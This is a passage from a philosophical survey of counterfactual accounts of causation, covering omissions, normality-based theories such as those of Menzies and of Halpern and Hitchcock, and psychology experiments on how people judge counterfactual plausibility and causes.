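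She concedes that closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral responsibility. For example, Billy nearly pours salt into Suzy's drink as a mean joke but decides against it, unaware that she will die without a dose of electrolytes. The world where he saves her is very close, but he is not to blame for her death. So one could say that the absent gardener is to blame for the plant's death without being a cause of it. But people also say that he caused it, and closeness was supposed to explain that judgment.

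The neighbour raises the opposite difficulty. Helen Beebee objected that people single out whoever promised to water a plant because of the promise itself, not because of any difference in how close the worlds are. Bernstein agrees that promises don't make worlds closer. In *Omission Impossible* she concludes that anyone near the plant could have watered it and so "omissively causes its death". Elsewhere she supports this kind of verdict with the case of two surgeons who stand idle in an operating theatre while a patient dies, one on call and the other waiting for a lift home. Both do seem responsible, but that may be because everyone has a duty to save a life if they easily can, whereas nobody has a general duty to water other people's plants.

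### Starting from a normal world

Menzies proposed comparing what happened with how things normally go. As Lemeire (2015) summarizes the idea, when a system deviates from its normal course, the cause is whatever made the difference. In the normal course of events, the gardener waters the plant, the Queen doesn't, and the plant lives. Of their two failures to water it, only the gardener's departs from this default world.

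Menzies made the truth of a causal claim depend on what counts as normal, which can vary with context. Lemeire mentions a famine that one could trace either to a drought or to a government's failure to prepare for it. The government's failure is the departure from normal if droughts are common and governments usually store grain, while the drought is the departure if nobody expects the government to do anything.

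Christian List and Menzies also weakened the link to the actual world, but kept similarity. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, they propose a two-sided test. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if:

1. G is present in every relevantly similar situation where F is present; and
2. G is absent in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent.

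For example, a patient takes 150 mg of a drug and recovers. Any dose of 150 mg or more would have cured this illness, and no smaller dose would. The possible doses are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg.

| Suggested cause | Do all patients like this one recover with it? | Do they all stay ill without it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dose above 50 mg | no, 100 mg is too little | yes |
| A dose of exactly 150 mg | yes | no, 200 mg also works |
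| A dose of at least 150 mg | yes | yes |

Only the last passes. The first condition excludes causes that are not specific enough, and the second excludes causes that are too specific.

Under Lewis's rule, the first condition would be redundant, since it is automatically met when F and G are both actually present. Lewis arranges possible worlds in nested spheres around ours, with more similar worlds in smaller spheres. His innermost sphere contains only the actual world, which logicians call strong centring. List and Menzies require only weak centring, which means the innermost sphere must contain the actual world but may contain others. The first condition then requires G to be present in all the F-worlds in that sphere.

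This change can distinguish the gardener's failure to water the plant from the Queen's. The example has only three worlds. In the actual world, nobody waters the plant and it dies. It lives in the other two, the gardener's world, where only he waters it, and the Queen's world, where only she does. The table shows the result of applying the two-sided test to each person's failure.

| Worlds in the innermost sphere | Is the gardener's failure a cause? | Is the Queen's? |
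|---|---|---|
| The actual world only | yes | yes |
| The actual world and the gardener's | yes | no |
| All three | no | no |
| The gardener's world only, with the actual world next | yes | no |

In the second row, the Queen's failure does not meet the first condition. She does not water the plant in either central world, but it lives in one because the gardener waters it.

In the third row, we replace the Queen with the neighbour who walks past every day and treat the gardener's watering and the neighbour's as equally close. Neither failure then guarantees the death, since the other person might have done the watering. So neither failure is a cause, whereas on Bernstein's view both are causally relevant.

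The last row puts a default world at the centre and leaves the actual world outside, so centring fails. This gives the usual answer even for the gardener who moved abroad, if we still regard his coming as normal. But even when a supposition is actually true, the closest world where it holds may not be our own. Suppose the gardener fails to come, a freak storm waters the plant, and a freak frost then kills it. In the most normal worlds where he does not come, there is no storm and the plant dies of thirst. In the most normal worlds where he comes, it lives. By the two-sided test, his failure caused the plant to die, although the frost killed it. To avoid this, we would have to count death by frost and death by thirst as different effects, or hold some of the actual weather fixed.

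### How large is the centre?

The table also shows how much depends on which worlds are in the innermost sphere. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that List and Menzies don't explain which worlds belong there. Suppose you wave for a taxi, and the candidate causes are your intention to wave for a taxi and your intention to wave. If you wave for a taxi in every world in the innermost sphere, both pass the test. If the sphere also includes worlds where you wave at a friend instead, only the more specific intention passes. If it also includes worlds where you intend to wave for a taxi but get distracted, neither passes.

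Ordinary judgements about counterfactuals do not seem to settle the size. Anna bets Beth that if she flicked a switch, the light would come on. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the wiring was loose and the light might easily have stayed off. Jäger takes this as evidence that ordinary counterfactuals obey strong centring.

List and Menzies argue against strong centring. If you stirred sugar into your tea, it would taste sweet, but it does not follow that it would taste sweet if you stirred in both sugar and castor oil. Under strong centring, this inference cannot lead from truth to falsehood when you actually add both. List and Menzies think the inference should be equally bad whether or not you add both, because when we predict or decide we often don't know whether a supposition will turn out to be true. Jäger sees no reason why the two cases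 should match. If you already believe the tea is sweet and then learn that both went in, it is reasonable to become more confident that it would be sweet with both.

Jäger also thinks the second condition can fail to exclude causes that are too specific. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red. Scientists draw one of two discs from a box, one crimson and the other blue, and the pigeon pecks at the crimson one. The specific shade seems irrelevant, since the pigeon would have pecked at any red disc. But if the disc had not been crimson, it would have been the blue one, and the pigeon would not have pecked. So being crimson passes the test along with being red.

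### Sensitive causes

One can keep strong centring and still ask how easily a causal connection would have broken down. Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) does this, building on examples from Lewis. If someone fires a large bullet at a victim from point-blank range, the causation is insensitive, because the victim would still have died if the weather, the time or the room had been different. In another example, Lewis writes a strong letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The disappointed rival moves to a distant city, marries and has children, and one of the rival's descendants eventually dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have existed, so the death depends on the letter. But this connection is sensitive, since almost any change along the way would have broken it, and people are reluctant to say that the letter caused the death.

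As List and Menzies explain, Woodward agrees with Lewis that "if c occurred, e would occur" is true whenever both events occur. He adds that people care whether it would remain true in somewhat different circumstances, and care less whether "if c did not occur, e would not occur" would.

The idea works well for the Queen. "If she doesn't water the plant, it will die" is true, but would have been false if the gardener had done his job. "If the gardener doesn't water it, it will die" would have been false only if it had rained or somebody else had watered the plant. His failure is therefore the less sensitive cause. The gardener who moved abroad is again a problem, because circumstances in which he turns up are now far-fetched. The plant would have died in nearly all the realistic circumstances where the Queen did not water it, so her failure becomes about as insensitive a cause as his.

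### Ranking worlds by normality

In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock let normality affect what counts as a cause without affecting counterfactuals. They start from the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, use its equations to work out what would have happened, and add a normality ordering that ranks worlds by how typical or proper they are. The ordering is reflexive and transitive, but some worlds may not be comparable.

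Call a world a witness for a cause if it shows, by the original definition, that the effect would have been absent without that cause, perhaps with other facts held fixed. The new requirement is:

witness ⪰ actual world

The symbol ⪰ means "is at least as normal as". If no witness meets this requirement, the candidate is not a cause. If several candidates have witnesses that meet it, the one with the most normal witness is the best cause.

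In Halpern and Hitchcock's main example, the weather is hot, a neighbour does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. They would have lived if the weather had been cool or the neighbour had watered them. Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's failure was a cause, and Halpern and Hitchcock represent each opinion with a different ordering.

| Opinion | How normal is a world where the neighbour waters the flowers? | What caused the flowers to die? |
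|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | less normal than the actual world | the heat |
| Omissions are second-class causes | at least as normal as the actual world, but less so than one with cool weather | mainly the heat, but also the neighbour's failure |
| Omissions are full causes | as normal as a world with cool weather | both equally |
| It depends on the neighbour's duties | at least as normal as the actual world only if the neighbour was supposed to water them | the heat, and the neighbour's failure if there was a duty |

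The third opinion brings back the original problem, since it also counts all the neighbours nobody had asked as causes. The fourth distinguishes the gardener's omission from the Queen's. The first needs a clear distinction between acts and omissions, and there isn't always one. For example, if a film hero survives poison gas by holding her breath, it is unclear whether she did something or failed to breathe.

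Treating some worlds as incomparable also helps exclude another kind of unwanted cause. An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The original definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival because it would have made the difference if there had been poison. The witness, a world with poison and no antidote, is less typical than the actual world because of the poison but more typical because there is no antidote, so Halpern and Hitchcock treat the two worlds as incomparable. The witness is therefore not at least as normal as the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause.

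The same rule causes trouble in the case of the gardener who never keeps appointments. His coming would be normal because he ought to come, but abnormal because he never does. If we can't say which kind of normality matters more, the world where he comes can't be compared with the actual one, and his failure to come is not a cause. Jonathan Livengood raised a similar case with Halpern and Hitchcock, and asked whether people could avoid responsibility by becoming known for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that a negligent person is no less to blame for having that reputation, but that people would attribute some of the causation to whoever chose such an unreliable helper.

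The definition also has trouble with a gardener who always waters a plant, as he should, and the plant lives. The witness is a world where he neglects it, which is less normal than ours, so the definition implies that his watering did not cause the plant to survive. This seems wrong, given that he can cause the plant's death by not watering it. One of the paper's referees raised the general worry that a typical event could never be a cause if its absence would be atypical.

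### Conversation or causation?

Lewis would keep norms out of the definition and treat the Queen's failure as a cause not worth mentioning in conversation, like the oxygen around a lit match. This keeps the theory simple, but if asked directly, most people would presumably deny that the Queen caused the plant to die.

Halpern and Hitchcock agree with Lewis that there is an objective structure of dependence and that practical interests affect which causes people select. They disagree with him about whether "actual causation" refers to all the causes or only to the selected ones. McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, argues that philosophers have confused two concepts, only one of which depends on our interests. If so, Lewis's list of causes and the shorter list most people would give may both be correct.

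The main objection to including normality is that causation should not depend on our rules. Suppose twin brothers live next door, and both stay indoors all week while your plant dies. Only one of them has signed a contract to water it, but they behave in the same way, and either could have saved it. If only the signer's failure is a cause, the causal difference between the twins comes from a signature that had no effect on the plant.

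In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock accept that their account has a subjective element, but they locate the objective part of causation in the equations. They regard actual causation as a more specialized notion that people use to assign responsibility after the event. Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe have argued that this notion helps people find the right thing to change, and it does make more sense to change what the gardener does than what the Queen does. Experiments also suggest that norms affect what people call a cause. But we must be able to identify the norms without already knowing the causes. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule such as "don't cause problems" would be useless, because we could not tell who had broken it until we had decided who caused the problem.

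Some defaults do not involve rules or values. One could take a system's default to be its state at some starting time, or the way it develops if nothing disturbs it. In Newtonian physics, for example, an undisturbed moving body keeps moving at the same speed in a straight line. These defaults may suit physics, but they do not distinguish the gardener from the Queen. If nobody is watering the plant at the start, the gardener's failure to water it departs from the default no more than the Queen's does.

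## How people judge similarity and causation

Lewis held that people's explicit opinions about similarity differ from the ordering behind their counterfactuals, and his evidence was an informal survey that Bennett had reported in 1974. Psychologists have since run much larger experiments, but few test Lewis's theory directly. In some, participants judge how similar an imagined event is to a real one. In others, they judge what would have happened if something had been different, or to what extent one event caused another. In several, they judge how plausible an imagined alternative is.

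### Similar alternatives seem more plausible

In *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) asked young adults to describe 34 events they remembered from the past five years, half of them pleasant and half unpleasant. A week later, the participants spent 12.5 seconds imagining a better or worse version of each event. For example, someone who had tripped over a backpack in a chemistry class imagined jumping over it. The next day they imagined the same alternatives again and rated each on seven-point scales for similarity to the memory, plausibility and ease of imagining.

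Among the 44 people analysed, more similar alternatives seemed more plausible, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.51 depending on whether the memory was pleasant and whether the alternative was better or worse. The correlations between ease and plausibility were only 0.11 to 0.24. Similarity was therefore the best predictor, but even statistical models that included other factors accounted for only 18% of the variation in plausibility for worse alternatives and 24% for better ones. For pleasant memories, people on average rated better alternatives as much more similar than worse ones (3.99 against 2.72) but about equally plausible (4.31 against 4.23).

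Each person gave both ratings in one sitting, so a general feeling about an imagined event could have influenced both. *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility* (De Brigard, Henne and Stanley, 2021) reports seven studies with 6,405 participants. In some of the studies, people directed to attend to differences between an imagined world and the actual one judged the worlds less similar and tended to find the counterfactual less plausible. Attending to what was identical had the opposite effect. This is better evidence that similarity affects plausibility, although dwelling on differences might lower both ratings separately. It also supports Lewis's remark that similarity is shifty, since changing only people's attention changed how similar they thought the worlds were.

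Judgements about possibility show a related pattern. In *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, participants rated either whether 80 ordinary, unusual and impossible events were possible or how similar they were to events known to have happened. The average possibility and similarity ratings were strongly correlated, and the correlation remained significant without the events at either extreme.

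None of these studies measured causal judgements, and Lewis's truth rule is not about plausibility. As with the Queen and your plant, it can make a counterfactual true however implausible its supposition is. Stanley and colleagues instead describe Lewis as holding that people judge an alternative's plausibility by how close it is to actuality, though they say they are adapting his notion for psychology, whatever he intended. Their results are more relevant to Bernstein's view that an omitted act matters only if it happens in a world close to ours.

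The plausibility of an alternative may also depend on the causes people infer, rather than on resemblance. In *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (2023), participants were told about a fictional animal that had eaten one berry that day and judged how much it could plausibly have eaten instead. If only numerical resemblance mattered, amounts near one would always be the most plausible. But when the amount eaten was a clue to an earlier cause, participants inferred that cause and used it in their answers. For example, a single berry might suggest that food was scarce, and people would then imagine other amounts the animal could have found under that scarcity.

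According to an older idea, people find an alternative plausible because it is easy to imagine. Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026) tested this for alternatives to remembered events and rejected it in *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty*. *Plausibility sampling rather than difficulty influences sequential selection of episodic counterfactual thoughts* reaches a similar conclusion about which alternative people think of next. Both findings fit the weak correlations that Stanley and colleagues found for ease of imagining.

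### Worlds that differ more than they need to

In *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, Lucas and Kemp (2015) propose that people judging what would have happened consider a range of worlds, including some that differ from ours more than the supposition requires. Bennett's example of someone with four siblings illustrates why. The statement "If I had more siblings than I do, I would have exactly five" is true in the worlds that differ minimally from ours, but it seems reasonable to consider worlds with six siblings too.

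In Lucas and Kemp's model, a person imagines an alternative by copying each background condition in a causal model from the actual world with probability *s*, which they call stability. Otherwise, the person draws the condition afresh according to how common it usually is. If *s* is 1, the background stays exactly as it was, and if *s* is 0, the person ignores what actually happened.

In their example, frying bacon sets off a smoke alarm. Someone fries bacon 90% of the time, and on 90% of occasions the air currents would carry the smoke to the alarm. Nothing else sets it off. Today there was bacon and the alarm sounded. If the alarm had been silent, would there still have been bacon? With a stability of 0.5, the calculation is:

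1. The chance of bacon in an imagined world is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The chance of suitable air currents is also 0.95.
2. Suppose somebody had disabled the alarm. Its silence would then tell us nothing about the cooking, so the chance of bacon stays at 0.95.
3. Suppose instead that we had simply found the alarm silent. The chance of silence is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and the chance of bacon together with silence is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The chance of bacon, given silence, is 0.0475/0.0975, or about 0.49.

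Lewis excluded backtracking from the default reading of counterfactuals. Lucas and Kemp cite earlier findings that people backtrack more when they suppose they had observed something than when they suppose somebody had intervened.

Lucas and Kemp tested their model in six new experiments and on data from four by the psychologist Lance Rips, whose model includes only minimally different worlds. Suppose that either bacon or toast could have set off an alarm, but nobody cooked anything and the alarm stayed silent. If we imagine that it had sounded, Rips's model includes a world with bacon and a world with toast, but never one with both, however often people cook both. Lucas and Kemp conclude that their results are a serious problem for any theory limited to minimal changes. A stability of 0.53 best fitted their own data.

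### From alternatives to causes

A model of causal judgement also has to say what people do with the alternatives they imagine. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, compare their own answer with one that Icard, Kominsky and Knobe published in 2017. On the 2017 model, the strength of a cause is

strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

where p is how often people imagine the cause as present. Necessity is 1 if the effect would not have occurred without the cause, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the chance that adding the cause would bring about the effect in a situation where both were absent.

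For example, suppose people imagine the gardener failing to water the plant 10% of the time and the Queen failing 99% of the time. The plant dies only if neither waters it.

| Failure to water the plant | p | Necessity | Sufficiency | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gardener's | 0.10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| The Queen's | 0.99 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.109 |

The gardener's failure and the Queen's were both necessary, but the gardener's is a much stronger cause. If he has moved abroad and people imagine him failing 99% of the time, both failures have a causal strength of 0.99. The model then assigns him more blame than the Queen only on the assumption that, because he ought to do his job, people still imagine him doing it.

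Quillien and Lucas instead assume that people sample alternatives as in Lucas and Kemp's model, then judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the effect across the sample. Their participants played a game in which a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. They then saw somebody else win and rated, from 1 to 9, their agreement that the player won because of each coloured ball. In one study the player had drawn three coloured balls, and in the other the ball from urn C was black. The main analyses included 191 and 197 people.

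Quillien and Lucas's best-fitting stability was 0.73. The chance of imagining a coloured ball from urn A is then 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.05, or about 0.74, although only one ball in twenty there is coloured. The same formula, applied to every urn, gives these correlations with winning:

| Urn | Share of coloured balls | Correlation, three coloured balls drawn | Average rating | Correlation, black ball from C | Average rating |
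|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.33 | 5.52 | 0.66 | 7.65 |
| B | 50% | 0.46 | 6.52 | 0.47 | 6.36 |
| C | 95% | 0.19 | 5.12 | – | – |

When all three balls were coloured, people rated urn B highest. When the ball from C was black, they rated A above B. The model predicts this reversal because, with a black ball from C, people mostly imagine rounds in which the player needs coloured balls from both A and B, and a coloured ball is harder to get from A than from B.

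A single nearest world predicts neither result. If the player drew three coloured balls, changing any one of them still leaves two, so the win depends on none of them. If the player drew only two, the win depends equally on both. Quillien and Lucas also tried a model that keeps only the winning and losing rounds most similar to the actual one, but it failed to reproduce the ratings in three of their four studies. Another model, which did not use the actual round, also did badly.

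These ratings concern how important a cause seems, which Lewis set aside. Someone can think both coloured balls were causes of the win and still rate one higher. The results therefore do not contradict his definition, but they suggest that nearest worlds are not enough to explain how people choose among causes.

Which model is best depends on the experiment. In the two studies in the table, the correlation between predicted and average ratings was 0.99 for Quillien and Lucas's model and 0.67 for the 2017 model, though there were only five averages to predict. In another of their studies, 545 people judged a game that required balls of two colours, and the 2017 model did better, at 0.98 against 0.80. The 2017 model failed in a game with four urns where the player drew one more coloured ball than necessary. Since no single ball was necessary, it predicted higher ratings for the likely draws,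 but the 37 participants rated the unlikely ones higher (6.45 against 5.35).

### Differences between people

In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked the same people for both counterfactual and causal judgements. They taught 47 students that, in mice, hormone A usually causes hormone B, and either B or hormone C usually causes hormone D. Each student made 56 judgements, some about mice in general, some about what a particular mouse's hormones would have been if one had been different, and some about which hormone was responsible for D.

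Lucas and Kemp's model gave the best fit for about 40% of students, and a new model that also mixes the actual state with general expectations was best for 29%. For 21%, the best fit came from a model in which counterfactual questions are about mice in general, not the particular mouse. The median stability was 0.26, far lower than in the earlier experiments, and it varied widely between students. If stability measures how much people favour worlds close to ours, the strength of that preference seems to differ from person to person.

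The two leading models' predictions had correlations of about 0.95 with the average answers. For individual students, the average correlation fell to 0.64 for counterfactual judgements and 0.73 for judgements of responsibility. Some of the models' errors were systematic. When students imagined that a mouse with C but not B had lacked C, they seemed to assume that it would still have lacked B, whereas in the models, B could have appeared. Rehder and colleagues suggest that students held B fixed because it seemed independent of C. In Morgenbesser's example, people seem to hold the result of the toss fixed for the same reason.

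### Colliding balls and unused paths

Many psychologists study causation with written stories that state what would have happened otherwise, as Gerstenberg's review *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* points out. Participants don't have to work out the counterfactual themselves. In *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgments for Physical Events* (2021), Gerstenberg and colleagues instead had people judge collisions between balls, using pairs of cases with the same actual events but different outcomes for one ball if the collision hadn't happened. People's causal judgements differed greatly within these pairs. A model that simulates what would have happened also predicted the judgements better than one based only on features of the actual events.

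This is evidence against the intuition behind Lewis's quasi-dependence, that a process's surroundings don't affect whether it is causal. At least for these collisions, people also considered what the surroundings would have done.

Quillien and Lucas found something similar in a game like pinball. A flipper at the top sends a ball to the right, where a second flipper directs it into a bucket and the player wins. A third flipper, on the left, never touches the ball. The 357 participants rated how far they agreed that the player won because the top flipper sent the ball to the right. The average was 7.11 out of 9 when the left flipper pointed away from the bucket, and 4.95 when it pointed towards a bucket, so that the player would have won whether the ball went left or right.

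The second version has the same structure as the railway switch case, in which Hall, Andreas and Günther deny that Flipper's flip caused the train to arrive. As that view would suggest, participants rated the top flipper much lower when it made no difference to winning, but the rating of 4.95 is near the middle of the scale. Either many people were undecided or they disagreed with one another, and the individual ratings did vary widely.

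### Thinking about omissions

*Omissions, Causation, and Modality* (Henne 2019), a dissertation with experiments on causal judgements about omissions, argues that norms affect these judgements by changing which alternatives seem relevant. For example, it sounds right to say that you left a building unharmed because you didn't breathe toxic fumes if the air there is usually full of them, but wrong if nobody expected fumes, even though breathing them would have harmed you in both cases. Henne also finds that getting people to consider the relevant alternatives can reduce the effect of norms. This suggests that norms matter at least partly because they guide which alternatives people imagine, rather than because people think a broken rule is itself a cause.

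People also tend to judge actions to be more causal than omissions with the same outcome. Henne first explained this by how normal the alternatives seem, but later doubted that explanation because a newer model of causal judgement predicted results that the earlier one could not.

Khemlani, Bello and colleagues (2021), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, asked which possibilities come to mind when people read that an omission caused something. For example, the statement that not doing homework caused a student to fail is consistent with the student doing no homework and failing, and with the student doing the homework and passing. The theory that people represent an omission by contrasting these two possibilities predicts no preference between them. But when participants listed the possibilities consistent with such a statement, they tended to give certain ones first, most often and fastest. Khemlani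 and colleagues take this as evidence against the contrast theory, which resembles Bernstein's account. But her account is about what omissions are, so she could accept that people don't always think of the missing act.

They also describe an earlier experiment relevant to Lewis's causal chains. Participants read that lacking one fictitious medical condition causes a second, and that the second causes a third. About two thirds concluded that lacking the first causes the third. So people readily treat causation as transitive, but these participants read only general claims about unfamiliar conditions, with nothing to suggest an exception like the boulder and the hiker.

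### What would count against Lewis?

Lewis never claimed that offhand similarity was the right relation for evaluating counterfactuals, and his weights are supposed to depart from first impressions. The correlations between similarity and plausibility therefore do not confirm his theory, and it would not be refuted if people's similarity ratings failed to predict their counterfactual judgements. A more direct test, which none of these experiments ran in full, would ask the same people to compare worlds that differ in their miracles and in how long they match ours, to say what would have happened, and to say what caused what.

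Lewis could also say that he was explaining what causation is, not how people think about it. But he chose his weights to fit the counterfactuals that people accept. If those weights describe how people ordinarily use counterfactuals, people must have some way of reaching the same answers, even though few could state the weights. The most successful psychological models reach these answers without comparing whole worlds. They start with beliefs about what causes what, keep some background conditions as they were and vary others. On these models, people need causal knowledge to decide which alternatives are close, as Kment and Schaffer argued on philosophical grounds. That does not settle whether causation itself depends on similarity, since how people learn about causes could differ from what causation is.

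Some predictions of Lewis's theory hold whatever the weights are. Suppose that if Suzy had come to a party, Billy would have come, and that if Billy had come, Suzy would have. Suppose also that if Suzy had come, there would have been dancing. Then on any similarity ordering, there would have been dancing if Billy had come, because the nearest worlds where Suzy comes are also the nearest worlds where Billy does. In *Against Similarity*, McHugh and Klochowicz (2024) tested this inference pattern, called Reciprocity, in three scenarios. If people accept the premises and reject the conclusion, no adjustment of the weights can explain their answers. Lewis would have to say that they switched orderings between sentences, as he said of Jim and Jack's quarrel, and he would need independent evidence of the switch.
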